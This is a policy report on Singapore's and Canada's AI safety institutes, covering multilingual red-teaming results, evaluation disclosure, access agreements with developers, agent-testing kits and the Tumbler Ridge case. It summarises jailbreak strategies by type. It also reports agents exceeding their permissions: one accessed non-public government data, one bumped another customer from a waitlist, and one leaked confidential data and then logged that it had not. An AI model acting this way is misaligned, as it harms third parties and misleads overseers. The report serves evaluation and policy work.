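IMDA concluded that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most types of attack. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes the English versions as "far more secure", but the figures support a weaker claim. Unusual spelling worked much better in regional languages than in English, and using language gaps worked somewhat better. Presenting the request as another task worked about equally well in both, and appeals to custom or authority worked better in English.

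The comparison has other weaknesses. Participants faced the same seven challenges in both halves, so they had already practised by the second. If the regional half came second, some of the difference is due to practice, not language. The regional rates are also averages across countries, and IMDA doesn't say that it calculated the English rates the same way. One of its examples compares a failed English prompt with a successful Khmer one, but the two used different pretexts, as IMDA partly acknowledges.

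Vietnamese participants in the event found a weakness that let them finish the easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, including Malay. Developers therefore can't assume that fixing a weakness in one Asian language will fix it in the others, and they probably need native speakers to test each one. This difference between languages would be hard to find with an automatic test.

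### Work without published results

The Singapore institute also worked with Japan's on translating local safety benchmarks. Its website mentions the project only briefly and doesn't describe the benchmarks or the findings. Translating such benchmarks can be difficult. A question about illegal moneylending, for instance, may depend on local slang and law, so a literal translation could make it too easy or meaningless. Without published results, people outside the two institutes can't use what they learned.

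The same applies to most of the NRC's 13 projects. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the institute had "initiated" them, and that they cover deepfakes, robots and agents, as well as new benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. It does not list their titles, teams, budgets or end dates. The study of judges may be one of them, since it fits the description and the NRC did it for the institute, but neither source links the two.

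Some of the projects may deal with matters that the government can't discuss, and others had barely begun when the ministry counted them. Still, CIFAR names its project leaders and summarises their plans, so the public knows far more about CIFAR's research than about the research that the Canadian government directs.

### What evaluators should disclose

The Canadian institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, about 20 months after its launch. It was one of several posts that members of the international network wrote to accompany their joint guidance on evaluations. Singapore's post was about testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, using realistic environments and a mix of automatic and human scoring, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This closely matches Singapore's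 earlier work with Korea.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method, and name the exact model and settings. They should also report uncertainty, say how far people checked any automatic scoring, and disclose their relationship with the developer. The institute would make exceptions for material that could help an attacker, such as jailbreak techniques or questions about weapons. It also suggests keeping a large part of a test set private, because developers may otherwise train new models on the questions, by accident or on purpose.

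Evaluators may withhold findings from the public but still share them with others. The institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the details of a weakness to fix it. This helps an institute that publishes like a university but works for a government, since it can release a paper and pass the sensitive part to officials.

Its own scientists and its Singaporean partners had published three substantial reports in the two months before the post appeared. They could not have followed advice that didn't yet exist, but most of it was already familiar good practice, so the comparison is a fair one:

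| What the institute recommends disclosing | Study of judges (NRC and IMDA) | Agent test (Singapore and Korea) | 2026 challenge (IMDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models | All named | Called only Models A to D | Both named |
| The scoring | Full instructions to the judges | Full checks for two example tasks | Points system and types of attack |
| Uncertainty | No confidence intervals | Numbers of runs, but no intervals in the results | Neither intervals nor numbers of attempts with the success rates |
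| Human checks | Some verdicts in English and Hindi | A 10% sample of runs | Little need, since a correct secret phrase proves success |
| Links to developers | No mention of the agreement with Cohere | Impossible to check without the models' names | Thanks both developers for their support |

All three reports lack confidence intervals, which the institute wants in almost every evaluation. A confidence interval is the range of scores a tester could expect from repeating the test with similar questions. In the institute's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

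Baek and colleagues give the number of runs for the agent test, so the same calculation is possible there. The best model had 35 clean runs out of 60 in Singapore's system and 21 out of 60 in Korea's. The 95% intervals, roughly 46% to 70% and 24% to 48%, barely overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the calculation treats the 60 runs in each system as independent, when they were ten repeats of six tasks. The uncertainty about how the model would do on new tasks is therefore greater, perhaps much greater. Readers can't calculate intervals for IMDA's success rates, because they don't know whether 26% means 26 attempts out of 100 or 260 out of 1,000.

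Leaving the models in the agent test unnamed is a bigger departure from the advice. Baek and colleagues say only that two of the three agents were large closed models and one was a large open-weight model, all available through a commercial-style connection. Anonymity keeps attention on the method and avoids a quarrel with developers. But a company choosing an agent to handle customer records can't learn which of the three leaked least, and another institute can't repeat the test on the same models.

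IMDA's report may reveal too much to attackers, since it prints some successful prompts and suggested strategies for each of the seven applications. The Canadian institute's public reports would omit material that helps attackers. IMDA's report probably does more good than harm, because the applications were artificial, many of the techniques are well known, and it pairs the weaknesses with advice on fixing them. Still, the two institutes seem to set different limits on what they publish.

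The study of judges has a smaller gap. It does not mention that, by the time it appeared, the Canadian institute had a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, which makes Command A, one of the six judges. The institute now tells evaluators to disclose such relationships, and a sentence about this one would have let readers judge for themselves whether it mattered. Nothing suggests that the agreement influenced the results, which are unflattering to Cohere. Command A had the lowest agreement with the other judges on whether an advice answer gave enough warnings.

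## How the two institutes get access to models and confidential information

Neither institute needed special permission for the tests it has published, because the models were already on sale or free to download. Developers must consent to deeper access, since neither institute has the legal power to demand it. In both countries, officials have negotiated with the developers.

### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

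Anyone can test the public product by sending it prompts. This shows what the product refuses, which tricks get past its safeguards, and whether it is less safe in Telugu than in English. These tests reveal less about the underlying model, because the product also includes filters and sometimes other models. For example, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when Fable 5 users ask certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's chatbot passes them to a different model, Opus 4.8. A tester who asks a hacking question and gets a harmless reply may therefore be testing Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic began notifying users when it blocks and redirects a request.

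A version with the safeguards removed lets a tester measure what the model can do. Suppose the public version completes five of 100 hacking tasks. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may be good at it and usually refuse. If the version without safeguards completes 60, anyone who gets past the safeguards will gain a lot, but if it completes six, the safeguards hardly matter. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would allow much of this comparison. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), but only approved organisations can use it.

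Testers can often remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards by training it a little further. A university laboratory could therefore make the comparison on Gemma 2 without any special arrangement with Google. It can't do this with closed models, which include most of the world's strongest.

Testers with access to an unreleased model can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it or postpone the launch. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not name Singapore or Canada among the testers. Results from early testing may not hold for the released model, because the developer may keep changing it before the launch.

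Prompting a model cannot reveal how a company trained it or whether the company's staff follow its safety rules. For that, a tester needs internal documents and people to question. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Testers with only the public product could not have discovered this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since suggested giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The closest either institute is known to have come to such access is the Canadian institute's access to OpenAI's "protocols" after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, reported in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

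### The agreements with Cohere, Microsoft and Anthropic

Both governments have signed memoranda of understanding with developers that cover testing:

| Developer | Signed for the state by | Date | Subject | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | The Canadian institute, through ISED | 2025 | Safety research and testing | No public commitment |
| Microsoft | IMDA | 12 June 2026 | Joint test methods, exchange of good practice | The two will "explore ways" to get it |
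| Anthropic | Singapore's digital ministry | 13 October 2026 | Evaluation, testing standards, incidents, adoption of AI | No priority access before release |

Memoranda like these usually create no legal duties, and none of the signatories has described any part of these three as binding. Parties often make confidentiality terms an exception, so the memoranda may include enforceable promises to keep information secret, but an enforceable promise to provide a model is much less likely. Neither institute has published a test of an unreleased model since signing.

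The Canadian government has said the least about its agreement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites it in a briefing note as an example of the institute's partnerships with industry, but doesn't say which models Cohere will provide or at what stage. In the NRC's study of AI judges, the scientists used Cohere's model through a commercial service, so the study gives no sign that the agreement had changed how the institute gets models. But they may have started the study before the agreement, and they didn't need special access.

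IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Microsoft is not a leading developer of advanced models, but IMDA pointed out that it has its own language model and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. The cloud service is of limited help because other customers can buy the same access, and Microsoft presumably can't let a government test another company's model before its release. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British institute and the US centre.

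Singapore's agreement with Anthropic is the most detailed. The company plans to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's "AI safety, security and assurance institutions" and to share research and data with the government, according to ANI's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. It will also offer expertise as Singapore develops its AI rules, a delicate role because those rules may cover Anthropic itself.

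Chng Kai Fong, the digital ministry's permanent secretary, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the agreement on 13 October 2026, a day before the company announced it at the opening of its Singapore office. The relationship began in 2023, when Anthropic joined a testing programme run by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*.

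Koh (2026), in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, reported that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. The agreement does cover testing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. So Singapore can expect help with testing models already on sale. That could still be valuable if Anthropic shares its own test results or explains how its safeguards work.

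Singapore's government and Anthropic seem to differ on how quickly information about incidents should be shared. On the day of the signing, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his government and others wanted "full transparency immediately" when something went wrong. Sellitto promised to share information "as quickly as we responsibly can". Because the agreement is voluntary, Anthropic decides how quickly that is.

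Singapore is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its customers. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, and more than 1,500 staff at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. GIC has no known role in the institute, and there is no evidence that its investment has influenced any test. But the Canadian institute advises evaluators to disclose their relationships with developers, and by that standard a Singaporean report on Claude should mention the investment.

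Singapore's other big agreement with an American developer is a memorandum that the digital ministry, MDDI, signed with OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million. The ministry's three stated aims are to promote applied AI, train people and widen access to the technology. They do not include testing OpenAI's models.

### What university researchers can use

NTU signed neither of Singapore's two testing agreements, but researchers at its Digital Trust Centre may still take part in them. Anthropic has promised exchanges with "institutions", which would include the centre if the word covers the whole institute. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and the institute also held a session to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating models. Neither Anthropic nor the ministry has said whether NTU's researchers will handle models or confidential data.

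NTU's researchers could contribute without access to a restricted model by writing an automated test for IMDA to run on it. IMDA would then send back the scores. This would keep secrets within the agency, but the researchers would be unable to read the model's answers. In the agent test by Singapore and South Korea, people who read the runs found failures that the scores had missed. Researchers who saw only the scores would be unable to notice such mistakes in their own test.

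For NTU to get direct access, its researchers would have to accept the developer's confidentiality terms, or IMDA would have to temporarily take some of them on as staff. Either would be hard for doctoral students, who need to publish their work.

Japan's AI Safety Institute itself signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. It is part of the government, so there was no question of whether a university centre could sign for the state. This suggests Singapore's choice of host had some effect on who signed its agreement. But the agreement's breadth may explain as much, since it also covers skills, small businesses and the public sector, which are more the ministry's responsibility than IMDA's or NTU's.

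In Canada, academics can get help from a developer without going through the institute. In July 2026 Anthropic committed $10 million to Canadian institutions and offered universities and AI institutes credits to use Claude, according to *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* (Nichols, 2026). The credits could substantially help a CIFAR-funded team with a small computing budget, but they pay for use of the product, so they don't give researchers access to unreleased models.

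### A restricted model for Canada, outside the institute

Canada got access to one model that the public could not use, but not through its safety institute. Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most capable model for hacking and cybersecurity, only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June 2026 the company added about 150 organisations to the programme. Evan Solomon confirmed that the Canadian government was among them, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

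Access to Mythos went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The purpose was mainly to find and fix weaknesses in government systems and critical infrastructure, not to evaluate the model, so the safety institute was not the obvious recipient. Even so, an evaluator could learn a lot from watching the model work on real systems. Neither Solomon nor Anthropic has said whether the cyber centre shares what it learns with the institute. The centre's staff could probably discuss much of it more easily with ISED or the NRC than with a professor on a CIFAR grant.

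### Dependence on American companies and American rules

Ten days after Solomon's announcement, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get its permission before letting any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software weaknesses.

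This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced AI model for national security reasons, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Under the American rules, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export. The review warned that companies might also have to control access through software that sends requests to the model automatically. Institutes normally test models this way, with a program in Singapore or Ottawa sending thousands of prompts to a company's servers.

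The order lasted 18 days. The government eased part of it on 26 June, which let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted it on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the administration. The headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), published on 26 June, indicates that the first release excluded foreign organisations. OpenAI set the public release for 9 July, according to AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). Foreign testers therefore had to wait about two weeks longer than the first American users.

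Neither institute has reported that the restrictions disrupted its work. Both lost Fable 5 for the same period as everyone else. The models they name in their published tests are older, and the order did not cover them.

The effect on the Canadian cyber centre is less clear. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, which should have included Mythos Preview, the version available when Canada joined Glasswing. But Anthropic had planned to upgrade the programme's members to Mythos 5, and it restored US organisations' access to that model first. At the start of July it was still discussing access for international partners with the US government, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. BetaKit asked Anthropic and the cyber centre whether Canadian organisations had regained access, but had no answer as of 2 July, according to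 Riehl (2026), in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*.

A 19-day gap would be a serious problem for a testing team that had to report before a launch, though it would hardly affect a professor with a two-year grant. The order also showed how little a memorandum with a company can guarantee. Anthropic can promise Singapore a technical exchange, but the US government may not allow one on a particular model.

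Access through a cloud provider would not have helped, because Anthropic also had to restore its models on Microsoft's cloud service after the order ended. IMDA had signed its agreement with Microsoft on 12 June. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that day in Washington, which was already the morning of 13 June in Singapore.

Anthropic now says that it is working to bring its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore. Local hosting may help customers who need to keep data in the country, but it would not have avoided the June order, which depended on the user's nationality rather than the location of the servers. Singapore and Canada also cannot assume that the US government has given up the power to impose such an order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Those could cover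 which foreign bodies may see a model first.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). He had a commercial reason to say so, since Cohere competes with American developers, but the risk he pointed to is real. Canada's agreement with Cohere helps here because an order against an American company would not stop Cohere from opening its models to the Canadian institute. But the agreement can't replace access to American models, which were the ones that alarmed governments in 2026.

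### Access through the United Kingdom

An institute that can't test a new model itself may be able to learn about it from an ally that has tested it. On 13 October 2026, the day Singapore signed with Anthropic, Solomon was in London to renew Canada's partnership with the United Kingdom, which dates from May 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards, share more information and hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of new models and on ways to evaluate them.

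Canada and the United Kingdom plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, intelligence partners with long-established ways to share classified information. If the British institute found that an unreleased model could help attackers break into power stations, it could in principle warn Canadian officials without making the weakness public. Singapore is not a member. It has its own AI safety agreement with the United Kingdom but would need a separate arrangement for classified findings.

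The governments made a weaker commitment to joint testing, saying only that they were "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These would be particularly useful to Canada. A Canadian scientist who spent six months at the British institute could learn its unpublished methods, and the two institutes could divide up the tests of a new model. But the British institute gets access through its own arrangements with developers, so a company would probably have to agree before Canadians could take part. American rules could also restrict Canadian access. In June, the US order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic described no exception for allies.

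ISED does not mention CIFAR or universities in its statement. The partnership is between the two countries' institutes, and CIFAR's programme is part of the Canadian institute, so the programme's researchers are not formally excluded. They could probably take part in exchanges about methods and good practice, as some already do through the British-led Alignment Project.

A researcher normally needs a security clearance and an official reason to see classified material shared through Five Eyes channels, and a CIFAR grant provides neither. Even a professor with a clearance could not share what she learned with her students or publish a paper about it. If she later published similar work, she might also have to show that none of it came from the classified material.

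NRC scientists are better placed to receive confidential information because they are public employees, although some would still need clearances. ISED and the NRC therefore most likely use the sensitive channels, while CIFAR's researchers get whatever the government can safely tell them. For example, an official could ask CIFAR to research a general type of weakness without revealing which model had it.

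### The leaders' call for mandatory testing

All of these arrangements depend on the consent of a developer, an ally or the US government. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and Canada's, Mark Carney, supported replacing some of that consent with a requirement. They and 20 other leaders signed a joint statement initiated by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president. The statement is almost certainly what ISED calls the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which was launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September.

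The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They urged UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify that companies met them.

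The statement does not bind companies. A company can adopt testing voluntarily and later drop it, so testing will become mandatory only when governments pass laws. Canada or Singapore could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. A developer might then delay its launch there or skip a small market altogether. This would be harder if all 22 countries had the same rule, which is a good reason for smaller countries to act together.

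"Qualified" and "sufficient" would also need definitions. If "qualified" meant having a security clearance and a secure laboratory, IMDA and the NRC would probably meet the standard before most university researchers. If it meant having a record of sound published research, NTU's and CIFAR's researchers would have a stronger claim. "Sufficient" access could mean anything from a few days with the finished product to access to both a version without safeguards and the company's own test results.

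Developers did not sign the leaders' statement, but in November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed an international declaration on AI safety and security alongside Canada and other countries (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Canada now has a memorandum or a shared declaration with each of these companies, but has announced no right to test any of their models before release.

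## How findings reach ministers, regulators and companies

Neither institute can order a company to change its product, so a finding has an effect only if a minister, a regulator or the company acts on it. In Singapore, IMDA incorporates findings into voluntary guidance for companies. Canada's institute has published much less guidance, and its best-known advisory task began in March 2026, when a minister asked it to look into OpenAI after a mass shooting.

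### Singapore's test kit for AI agents

In January 2026 the Singapore government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which describes how organisations can use AI agents responsibly. That month it also released a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, such as chatbots. On 14 October IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a second kit for testing agents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

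Ng gave three examples of what can go wrong. An experimental OpenAI agent accessed non-public information in an Australian government system. Another agent, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A third, made by Meta, gave a buyer the home address of a seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

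The kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. Applied to the gym booking, they might work like this:

1. The company notes that the agent can change records in the booking system, so it might interfere with other people's bookings.
2. A tester builds a copy of the system with a full class and a waiting list, then asks the agent for a place. The agent passes only if it joins the queue properly and nobody else's record changes.
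3. The tester reads the log as well as the agent's final message. The message may report a successful booking, while the log shows that the agent deleted another customer to get it.
4. After launch, the company sets an alert for any change to another customer's record. It repeats the tests whenever it switches to a new model or new booking software.

The kit also covers the tools and information an agent uses, whether it stays within its permissions, and whether the safeguards work. It is meant more for organisations that use agents, such as banks or shops, than for companies that build the underlying models, such as OpenAI or Google. A bank can limit what its agent may do but can't retrain the model. IMDA included case studies in the kit and plans to update it as companies send in feedback.

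### What the institute contributed

The Straits Times lists the institute among the bodies that IMDA consulted, along with government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne gives it a larger role, reporting that the kit "draws on work" by the institute and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a scheme for testing companies' AI applications. Neither report identifies a particular test or finding that the institute supplied.

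The timing is consistent with AsiaOne's account. The institutes' joint test of agents came out in July 2025, early enough to inform both the January framework and the October kit. Singapore's test with South Korea came out in mid-2026, in time to inform only the kit. Researchers in that test found that an agent had revealed confidential information and then recorded that it had not, which is a good reason to tell companies to read the logs. But testers elsewhere also read logs, so the match between the finding and the advice is weak evidence that one shaped the other.

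IMDA was also, to some extent, consulting itself, because Wan Sie Lee holds senior posts at the agency, the institute and the AI Verify Foundation, which helped to launch the kit. A finding that interests her can therefore reach the people who write guidance without a formal process. This is probably the strongest link between testing and policy in either country, and it runs through the government half of the institute. Neither news report mentions NTU or the Digital Trust Centre.

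Firms that run AI agents know which failures cost them money, and they are more likely to use a test they helped design. But they also have an interest in tests their products can pass. Google and Microsoft both sell AI agents, and the public can't tell which suggestions IMDA accepted or rejected.

### The AI Verify Foundation and its accredited testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, sets AI standards with the private sector. Companies can take part in it without joining the government. The foundation now also decides which testing firms businesses can regard as competent.

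Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, announced in May 2026, should help organisations find specialists to test their AI tools before release. On 14 October Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation assessed their testing skills, track record, ability to deliver and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular skills, and Ng warned that it doesn't mean a firm can test every kind of system. For example, a firm that can test chatbots well may know little about agents.

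Accreditation means that the foundation considers a testing firm such as Resaro competent, but it doesn't give a client's chatbot a government mark of safety. The client presumably chooses the firm, pays for the test and decides whether anyone else sees the result. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but company law usually requires an audit and makes much of it public. The programme, as described so far, doesn't require companies to commission a test or publish a bad result.

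The scheme lets Singapore do more testing than a small institute could do alone. The institute can develop a method once, IMDA can put it in a kit, and several commercial firms can apply it to hundreds of products. For this to work well, the firms would have to report problems back to IMDA, but neither news report mentions such a requirement.

### Guidance instead of law

Singapore has preferred voluntary rules for AI, and the October measures continue that approach. A company that ignores the agent framework or the starter kit breaks no AI law. Ng presented testing as a service to business, describing the aim as helping organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

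IMDA can revise a kit within months, while an act of Parliament would take longer and might be out of date by the time it passed. A small country also has little to gain from driving developers away. But voluntary guidance works best on companies that were already careful, and the companies most likely to release a badly tested agent are the least likely to read the kit.

Data protection law still applies. If an agent in Singapore gave out a customer's home address, a company that had followed the kit could show this to IMDA's data protection arm, and would find it easier to defend itself than a company that had done no testing. Guidance can therefore carry some legal weight even though it is not law.

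IMDA could go further in telecoms and media, which it does regulate. On 14 October Ng also announced a Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts, mostly from Singapore's telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI industries. The taskforce is due to publish a report on AI-related cyber threats in the first half of 2027, with guidelines and good practices. IMDA could probably use its existing powers to make some of these binding if telecoms companies neglected them.

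Singapore's prime minister had called for mandatory testing of advanced models only three weeks earlier, when he signed the joint statement at the United Nations. The two positions are compatible because the statement was aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models, which no small country can easily regulate alone, while the kit is for the many local firms that use them.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

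On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Ten days later OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. About a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* (Hindustan Times).

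Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February, and three other ministers joined him. Two days later the company's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained in a letter how it had handled the account. Its procedure worked roughly like this:

1. An automated system looks for signs of violence and flags an account.
2. A person decides whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case is serious enough for the police.
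3. OpenAI bans the user, refers the case to the police, or does both.
4. Another system looks for banned users who open new accounts.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and the company banned it, but the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer the case. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

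O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a time in the chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and local sources of help for people in distress, but she didn't offer the government's safety institute any access.

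The government wanted more, and on 27 February it warned that it could force changes through legislation, according to Reuters' *Canadian minister to meet with OpenAI's Altman to discuss safety measures* (2026). Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by video on 4 March, and then announced that Altman had agreed to reopen previously flagged cases and provide a report on the company's new detection systems. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review of old cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

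### Three versions of the minister's request

Solomon also announced that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute for help, but accounts of the task differ. It was to examine OpenAI's model, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). BetaKit reported that it would examine the company's promised report, and The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that it would assess the new safety protocols. These are quite different jobs:

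| Account | What the institute would examine | What it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Global News | The model | Access to ChatGPT, ideally with and without its safeguards |
| BetaKit | OpenAI's report on its new systems | The report and enough data to check it |
| The Logic | The safety protocols | Internal rules, past decisions and staff to question |

Testing the model would have been closest to the institute's usual work, but it would have missed the decision that caused the outcry. Marc Miller, the minister for Canadian identity and culture, called that decision "fundamentally a human error", because the automated system had flagged the account and people had chosen not to tell the police. An outside tester could send ChatGPT thousands of violent messages without learning when OpenAI's staff call the police.

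Judging that decision requires knowing how many accounts each possible rule would refer to the police and what the police later found out about those users. Only OpenAI and the police have that information. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year and that ten of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule sends 100 accounts to the police and catches four of the ten. A looser rule sends 1,000 and catches seven. The looser rule finds three more attackers, but it also sends the police the private chats of 897 more people who would have harmed nobody.

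People also disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low mandatory threshold for reporting chats could harm privacy, and compared such a rule to having Google monitor emails for the police. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. The institute could estimate how many people each rule would affect, but how much privacy to give up is a political decision.

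### From "all protocols" to "parameters"

Solomon had told OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". On 10 April he said "We will get accountability", according to CityNews, and announced that the institute had gained access to all of the company's protocols and was writing a report.

Twenty days later he described much less progress. The institute was still working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", he said, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. He thought they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info", which suggests that the institute had some of the material but not all of it.

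Solomon also said that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate", since "hard cases make bad laws". He complained that nobody outside OpenAI understood its threshold for acting on a user, which he called a "black box". If he had kept to this order, the institute's findings would have reached the government before it drafted a law. The government introduced its chatbot bill six weeks later.

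### What Canadian law required

When OpenAI reviewed the account in 2025, federal privacy law allowed but did not require companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life. Canada had no general AI law to impose such a duty.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would probably not have required a call to the police either. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems and let the minister order them to hand over records or undergo an audit. Those powers would have helped Solomon when he was negotiating for documents in April 2026. But the government expected to take about two years after the bill passed to write the main regulations, so the act might not have been in force by then even if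 Parliament had passed it in 2024.

The government returned to legislation in its national strategy of 4 June 2026. It promised stronger privacy protection, rules to protect users of social media and chatbots, and more capacity for the institute to evaluate models openly (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). It also plans to explore watermarks for AI-generated content. Western Standard noted that the strategy gave few details of how some of these measures would work. Within two weeks the government had introduced a bill on social media and chatbots and a separate privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026).

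Miller introduced the first of these, Bill C-34, on 10 June. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and be open about when they report users who intend to harm themselves or others. This responds directly to Solomon's complaint about OpenAI's "black box". But he made that complaint before the institute had full access, so the bill isn't evidence that the institute's work influenced the government.

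According to summaries by the government and law firms, the bill would require companies to disclose their threshold for calling the police but would not set one. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on the subject, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*. If the bill had been law in 2025, OpenAI could have published a high threshold, followed it and made no referral, though the commission's guidance might have persuaded it to act differently.

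It is also unclear whether the bill would cover ChatGPT. The bill defines a chatbot service partly as one that people could use to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concludes that ChatGPT meets the other four parts of the definition and that this part is the least certain. The wording is broad and does not require a company to have intended its chatbot to be a companion. The institute could help, since researchers can test whether a chatbot keeps up a friendship over many conversations.

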